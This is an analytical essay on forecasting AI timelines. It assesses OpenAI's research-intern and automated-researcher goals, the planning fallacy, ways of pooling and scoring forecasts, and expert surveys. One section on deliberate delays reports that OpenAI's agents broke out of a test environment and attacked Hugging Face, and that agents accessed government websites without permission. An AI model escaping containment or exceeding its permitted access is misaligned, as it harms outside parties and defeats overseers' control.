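The first descriptions of the intern were loose. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that it was supposed to speed up human research significantly. By March 2026, Pachocki was more specific. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he said people would be able to delegate to it tasks that take a person a few days.

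### The September announcement

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may get.

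The best-known figure from the report is that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each day people worked, but the figure measures running time, not output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

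By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For someone who works five days a week, that is about eight per working day. If this is comparable with the figure from two months earlier, running time grew 2.6-fold over that period, and research output probably grew much more slowly.

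In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report said that even in October, agents completed only 35% of such tasks unaided.

A task of "a few days" is longer still. On the time-horizon curve that fits OpenAI's October figures (a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours), an agent has about a 17% chance of completing a three-day task alone. That doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because human interns also need help. But if the goal had been to complete half of such tasks unaided, OpenAI would almost certainly have missed it.

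As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with uncertain outcomes. But OpenAI also published unflattering numbers, such as a 25% success rate on writing code for the systems that run its models.

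Other evidence suggests that the agents are at least as useful as interns. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than both a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers have also been asking each other for less technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for it. OpenAI seems to have met its first goal on time, by a lenient standard.

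### What would count as an automated AI researcher

OpenAI has described the 2028 goal in different ways. In October 2025, Pachocki's roadmap called for a fully autonomous system that could run its own research projects. In March 2026, he described many agents working together on hard problems in mathematics, the natural sciences and economics, while people set the goals. The September report describes an AI researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment (getting AI to follow human intentions). Kahn expects this AI researcher to set its own research questions.

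An observer should choose a test now, before OpenAI announces a result. For example, a person could state a research question in one paragraph and leave the AI to work on it for several weeks. The goal would count as met if experts outside OpenAI judged at least half of the results worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind, and the agents failed it in July 2026.

People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", and another had no confidence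 that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this answer implies that the agents multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. That is a large gain, but a system that could replace researchers should be worth far more to them.

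OpenAI's goal is easier than building a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which Lifland and colleagues expect to happen in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the chance of an SAR that year is somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down. If either forecast is roughly right, March 2028 is no longer an especially bold date for OpenAI's easier goal.

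### Dates that developers missed

Earlier AI projects with ten-year plans did badly. Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. By 1992, after more than $400 million in spending, the researchers had built working parallel computers, but the machines had none of the promised broad intelligence.

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984, planning to spend about a decade giving a computer common sense by writing down everyday facts as logical rules. In a 1990 progress report, he and Ramanathan Guha argued that the project might end within five years. Lenat's company was still adding to Cyc when he died in 2023.

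In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that researchers could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union began funding his Human Brain Project in 2013. After hundreds of neuroscientists protested about how the project was run, it turned mainly to building research tools. It had spent about €600 million when it ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. OpenCog's volunteers also missed their target date of 2020.

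Developers also miss release dates for new models, but usually by less. OpenAI first planned to release its 2025 open-weight model, which anyone can download, in early summer, but postponed it twice and released it on August 5. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta planned to release Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025, then moved the release to June and later to the autumn. Meta hadn't released it by the end of that year.

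Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has missed target dates for both AI capabilities and model releases. In 2020 he expected AI to become vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. xAI's Grok 3 model, due at the end of 2024, came out seven weeks late. Musk promised Grok 5 for the end of 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026, and xAI missed both dates.

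On November 10, 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK, so the prediction is open until February 10, 2027. After five misses and no successes, Laplace's rule gives his next date a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of being met. This estimate may be too low, because people remember Musk's misses better than his successes, and two of the five misses concern the same model.

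### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this kind of optimism the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). People estimate how long a project will take by imagining the steps of their own plan, and they neglect how long similar projects took, even when they know.

Kahneman's team was writing a school textbook and estimated that it needed about two more years. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

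In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy begins with the average for a reference class and moves towards the planner's estimate only as far as such estimates have proved accurate:

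Corrected estimate = class average + r × (planner's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. Suppose r is 0.2 for textbooks and teams that finish take 8.5 years on average. The two-year estimate then becomes 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years. The forecaster has to account separately for the 40% chance of never finishing.

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed the idea into reference class forecasting, which uses the whole distribution of past errors instead of the average. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which he wrote with Holm and Buhl, found that about nine in ten transport projects had cost more than planned. In later guidance for the British government, he recommended adding 40% to a railway's budget for a 50% chance of staying within the increased budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

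Computing projects have a higher risk of extreme overruns. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But a sixth of the projects went over budget by 200% and over schedule by almost 70%, on average. A forecaster who only added the average overrun would badly underestimate the risk of a very late finish.

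### Adjusting the March 2028 date

OpenAI gave itself 29 months for the automated AI researcher. Suppose an observer finds records of 20 comparable targets (the counts here are invented) and applies their overruns to those 29 months:

| Outcome of the past target | Number out of 20 | Same outcome for OpenAI's goal | Cumulative chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time or early | 5 | By March 2028 | 25% |
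| Up to 50% late | 6 | By June 2029 | 55% |
| 50% to 100% late | 3 | By August 2030 | 70% |
| More than 100% late | 2 | After August 2030 | 80% |
| Never reached | 4 | Never | 80% |

If the overruns in the second row are evenly spread, the chance of success reaches 50% around March 2029, a year after the announced date. The chance never rises above 80%.

The intern result should then raise the 25% chance of finishing on time. Suppose that projects that finish on time meet their intermediate goals 90% of the time, and other projects do so 50% of the time. Bayes' rule raises the 25% to:

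(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 38%

But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the intern goal. If developers that are behind schedule would still announce success 70% of the time, the chance rises only to 30%, because an announcement is much weaker evidence when the developer would probably have made it anyway.

The choice of cases matters more than the arithmetic. An observer who used only the Fifth Generation, Cyc, the Human Brain Project and OpenCog would put every case in the last row, while one who used only recent model releases would put most of them in the first two rows. The 2028 goal resembles the older projects in requiring new research ability, and the recent releases in coming from a company that releases better models every few months.

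### Whether past projects are a fair comparison

AI developers can use each new model to help build the next, whereas a half-built railway doesn't make the rest easier to build. The Human Genome Project is perhaps a better comparison. It began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished two years early, helped by enormous improvements in sequencing machines. Forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra have also found their recent predictions about AI too conservative, which one would not expect from a reference class of late projects.

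Developers also choose which goals to announce. Suppose a developer has ten internal goals, five with an 80% chance of success and five with a 20% chance. If it announces only the safer five, its public record will show about 80% success, although it reaches only about half of its goals overall. That record is still a good guide to the next announced goal if the developer chooses it the same way, but not if the developer announces it because it is ambitious.

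OpenAI's two goals may differ in this respect. In October 2025 the company probably knew most of what it would take to build an AI intern, which was due in eleven months. It couldn't have known as much about building a fully autonomous researcher, and setting a target more than two years away for it carried little immediate risk of embarrassment.

Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners give low estimates to get a project approved. AI developers have a similar reason to announce early dates when they need money. They may also have reasons to understate progress, since reaching a milestone can trigger safety measures they have promised, as with Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of progress. So a forecaster shouldn't automatically add time to every date a developer gives.

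### Delays that developers choose

A project can also miss its date because its managers decide to wait. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models for two weeks. In August its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

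OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from September 20 to October 1. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

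Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, less than 3% of the 29 months OpenAI had given itself for the automated researcher. This probably overstates the lost time, because researchers used the chips for other work. In the week after OpenAI put new restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Based on OpenAI's figures, total computing power for this work fell by only about 2%.

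Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The next day, Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project had modelled the same delay and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both views can be right, because Anthropic could lose its lead over a rival in six weeks while the date when someone reaches a dangerous capability hardly changes. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the later run can use its findings. The modelled effect of the 14-day waits is larger, at 37 days, probably because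 they apply to every new frontier model.

Moving staff might slow progress more than postponing the run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already moved. Suppose they come from a group of 1,000 people working on capabilities. With 10% less labour, software progress would continue at 0.9^0.55, or about 94%, of its previous speed under Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic would lose about 20 days of progress a year for as long as they stayed away.

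Outsiders can't easily check any of these delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so a company that had fallen behind could call the slip a safety measure. The critic still believes Anthropic did move something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

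When a developer misses a target, an observer should ask how much of the delay was deliberate before concluding that the problem is harder than expected. Deliberate delay and technical difficulty can overlap. Pachocki wrote in September that he expected progress to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in their ability to monitor AI, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. If nobody can work out how to monitor an automated researcher, that is both an unsolved part of the project and a reason to pause.

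Suppose OpenAI is exactly on schedule in December 2026, with 16 months of work left, but starts pausing for two months every year. If all work stopped during the pauses, it would need about 19 months and finish around the end of June 2028. If it lost only 15% of the work it would otherwise have done during the pauses, as the August computing figures might suggest, it would finish less than two weeks late. The delay would probably be longer than that, because experiments on smaller models can't fully replace work on the best one.

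## Pooling forecasts and scoring them

The methods described so far give different dates. In Thomas Kwa's simple model, AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032. Most of the AI Futures Project's November calculations put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and OpenAI's target for an easier goal is March 2028. Nobody knows which method will be best, so forecasters usually combine several, and the result depends on how they combine them.

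### Averaging probabilities, odds and dates

Suppose three people give a project a 2%, 20% and 50% chance of success by 2030. The average of their probabilities is 24% and the median is 20%. An observer can also convert the probabilities to odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and take the geometric mean:

(1/49 × 1/4 × 1/1)^(1/3) ≈ 1/5.8, which is a probability of about 15%

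Averaging probabilities makes sense when one of the three people has the right model and the observer can't tell which, as in the dispute over architectures. Averaging odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. If the first person had answered 0.01% instead of 2%, the average of the probabilities would barely move and the median would stay at 20%, but the average based on odds would fall from 15% to 3%. That change improves the forecast if this person knows something the others don't, but makes it much worse if they are just overconfident.

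All three methods give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. Say two people start at 50%, and each finds evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they found separate pieces of evidence, an observer who trusts both should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If they read the same report, the answer is still 80%.

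When the forecasts are dates, averaging the probabilities for each year is better than averaging the medians. For example, one model might have a median of 2028 and give a 95% chance of success by the end of 2031, while another has a median of 2040 and gives only a 5% chance by then. The average of the medians is 2034, but the average chance of success by the end of 2031 is 50%, so the median of the combined forecast is more than two years earlier.

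### Reweighting models by their results

An observer who trusts two models equally can adjust their weights as results come in. Suppose something happens to which the first model had given a 4% chance and the second a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the first model becomes:

(0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.02/0.12 ≈ 17%

The second model gets the other 83% of the weight. If the first model gives a 20% chance of a milestone by the end of 2028 and the second gives 70%, the combined forecast rises from 45% with equal weights to 62%.

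The second model ends up with more weight here only because the first did worse. Suppose the observer had also considered a third model, giving it 10% of the initial weight and splitting the rest equally between the first two. If the third model put the chance of the event at 60%, the updated weights would be 11%, 54% and 36% for the first, second and third models. Leaving out an unpopular model can therefore matter more than how one weights the others.

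A second surprise of the same size would raise the probability of the better of the two original models from 83% to 96%, but only if it was independent of the first. For example, when one new AI system sets records on two coding benchmarks in the same week, an observer should count that as little more than one result.

The observer also has to decide which results to count. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

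Both groups were much too cautious about AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did it in July 2025. Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups and updated only on that question would now give the experts 79% of the weight, but all 38 questions together give little reason to prefer either group. The AI questions are more relevant to an AI forecast, but there were only a few of them.

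### Allowing for errors nobody has found

Reweighting can't help when every model makes the same mistake, so forecasters also adjust the combined result by judgement. Eli Lifland's later date for the Automated Coder (AC) in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update was partly an allowance for unknown mistakes. Because the group has tested the new model much more thoroughly, he made a smaller allowance than in 2025, when he chose 2030 over the earlier model's December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks like the more accurate of those two dates.

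Brendan Halstead, who cut the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%, also cut its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. One way to arrive at those numbers is to assume a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in this case an AC has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035:

By 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

By 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

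A cut of ten points doubles the chance that an AC arrives after January 2035, from about 10% to 20%.

Halstead also adjusted the time between an AC and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave each simulated future a 25% chance of taking at least six months over this stretch, because real research has more steps than any model of it. Until recently, the group's model had left out one such step, the time developers need to retrain their AI after finding a better algorithm.

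Unknown errors in a model can mean that progress will be faster as well as slower. Halstead also capped the length of some simulations, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The next big departure from the model's forecast, Anthropic's speedup in November, was toward faster progress. A forecaster who doesn't know which way a model is wrong should move probability to both early and late dates, and should move the median only for a specific reason.

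### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest attempt to pool expert opinion on AGI is the series of surveys that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The table compares the resulting medians with those of the earlier rounds, both for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people and for the full automation of every occupation:

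| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Part of the gap between the two columns may come from the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The wording also differed, since only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

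A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the researchers named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Someone who had thought hard about the question would presumably give the same answer either way, so most respondents probably made up their answers on the spot.

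In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 survey's short-term predictions on 32 milestones and found that the researchers had placed six too early and six too late. They correctly predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay in 2023. Strangely, the 2022 survey did very badly on the same questions. Nine milestones came sooner than predicted, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT reached five of the nine about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019.

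Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds right, such as a few years for something that seems fairly easy, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. The typical predicted date was indeed about three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. If he is right, the 2016 survey's good score was partly luck and was not a reason to trust the 2022 survey.

The sample seems reasonably good. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, paid those who answered and kept the invitation vague so that people wouldn't decide whether to answer based on the topic. About 15% responded. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were a little less likely to answer and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but the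 results were unpublished as of October 2025.

### A standing panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

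The panel forecast whether and when AGI would arrive in its eighth round, in April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every such occupation, for at most five times what a person would cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

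The 2050 date is a conditional forecast. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the chance reaches 50% some years later. Strictly, panelists had to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks the others will argue about it until 2035 should answer 2035.

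An earlier LEAP question had a similar problem. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it.

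LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate AI progress on short-term questions. In late 2025 they predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that round closed. In the spring round, the median expert expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had finished. Later rounds covered other subjects, including the health and wealth that AI might bring (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

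Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which gives more weight to people with a good record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which Metaculus's forecasts clearly beat Laplace's rule. The advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI, at 0.88 points compared with 1.25 across all questions. A separate analysis on Open Philanthropy's site found that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a tournament about AI progress. But most of those questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, and some had little to do with AI capabilities, such as those about the speed of supercomputers used mainly for simulations.

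Metaculus's AGI forecasts have also moved earlier, from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. In February 2026 the site's median forecast was 2033, a decade and a half earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave a few months later, though the two use different definitions.

### The mathematical breakthroughs as a test

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve one, so the events of autumn 2026 are a good test of pooled judgement.

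LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter gave at least 50% and another quarter at most 10%. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. The pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and some believed that language models could never do creative mathematics.

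Smaller groups' forecasts were no bolder. In July 2025, traders on the play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. In November 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved would be solved by AI. Other Metaculus forecasters expected the next solution in 2031 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2059.

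OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, along with a version that a computer can check. The Riemann proof followed in November. AI therefore solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems within about 15 months of the LEAP survey.

LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly still resolve as "no", because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says this rule let him go down to 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because of Hassabis's remark.

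Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the question resolves as "no", Mayland's 2% scores 0.0004. A person who foresaw the breakthrough but overlooked the two-year rule and answered 70% scores 0.49, which is far worse than the score of someone who thought AI would never solve such a problem. To judge who understands AI, an observer would have to read the forecasters' reasons as well as their scores.

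The rule explains only some of the low forecasts. A solution from 2026 would have enough time to count by 2030, yet most of the panel gave that less than an even chance. The surveys of AI researchers had been further off. Their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and still 2037 in the 2022 survey.

### Grading AI 2027 before the story ends

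A forecast of AGI can't get a Brier score until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. By then the score is too late to help anyone, and a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. But a detailed forecast also implies many predictions about the years before, which can be scored now.

The scenario AI 2027 contains dozens of such predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared them with what had happened by early 2026 and expressed the result as a pace of progress, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that leading companies would be worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, taking six months instead of two, for a pace of about a third.

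| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Valuations of $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| OpenAI's annual revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon on the model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| AI's speedup of AI research | Well behind |

The speedup shows how hard such grading can be. After publication, Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was therefore about the same as their old estimate for the beginning, which made it look as if almost no progress had occurred. Much of the error was in the starting estimate rather than the pace. The time horizon was also hard to grade because the original graph contained a mistake. Measured against that graph,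 the pace was only 0.66.

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%. To turn this into a date, divide the time the scenario allowed by the pace. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, so it allowed 21 months for the first and 33 for the second:

21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

They then allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

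The 65% also depends on how one pools the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped them into categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they trust those figures less. Using 84% instead of 58% would move the forecast date for the automation of coding from April 2028 to May 2027, before allowing for slower growth.

In August the group raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may have come from dropping several old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. The scenario was more clearly wrong about parts of mid-2026. As far as the group could tell, China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against current AI agents. The group's largest numerical error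 was in predicting public attention to AI.

The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, but they published their failures and a spreadsheet of every prediction, so anyone can redo the calculation. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the pace will stay constant. If AI research speeds up as the scenario describes, an early delay of a few months could stay that size instead of growing. If developers run into a problem the scenario ignored, an average over the easy early predictions wouldn't help anyone foresee it. Kokotajlo moved his AC forecast by only one month based on this method, which seems about the right weight to give it.

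Forecasts can also be tested without any predictions about the near future, by checking whether forecasts for a fixed date move in both directions over time. A sensible forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 can't also expect to give it 40% next year, because then they should already say 40% now. They might think they have an even chance of going up to 50%, but only if they have the same chance of going down to 10%. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, markets and models had all moved earlier over about five years. The evidence may have kept surprising people, but the same pattern would appear if forecasters were too slow to change their minds. Kokotajlo's median moved later in 2025 and then earlier again in 2026, and the AI Futures Project said in its spring update that it had told readers to expect changes in both directions.

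### Good scores next year and good forecasts of AGI

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
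| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were more accurate on benchmarks than on AI's effects in the world. One question about the risk of AI persuading people was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework partway through the year.

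Half of these forecasters expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their good record does little to support that date, because the forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored just as well, or very slightly better. If both groups predicted the results equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the relative weights on their views unchanged. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects automation to take decades, could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what a high score means for AGI.

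Such a test can distinguish between the two camps only on questions where they disagree, such as how much research AI will complete without help or how much employers will pay for it. They disagreed about revenue, which grew faster than even this optimistic group expected.

The group was also far from typical. AI Digest found its forecasters mostly through X and its newsletter, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Their median forecast was 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2047 median from the researchers Grace surveyed, who had answered a very similar question a little over a year before. Results vary so widely between surveys of different people that the answer depends largely on who is asked. An observer can at least check whether a published median comes from people who sought out a survey on AI progress or from people the organisers picked.

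A large number of forecasters is less reassuring than it looks, because they read the same things. Suppose each person's median date for AGI has a typical error of four years. If the errors were independent, averaging ten people would reduce the error to 4/√10, or about 1.3 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to:

4 × √(0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 3.0 years

With a hundred people it would still be 2.8 years. METR's time horizons, for instance, went into the AI Futures Project's models, Cotra's forecasts and LEAP's questions, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all of them. The methods are therefore less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. It is reasonable to defer to someone who knows more, as Kokotajlo did when he chose a slower growth rate for AI's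 usefulness in coding than the data suggested to him. But an observer who averages his forecast with those of the colleagues he deferred to counts their opinion twice.
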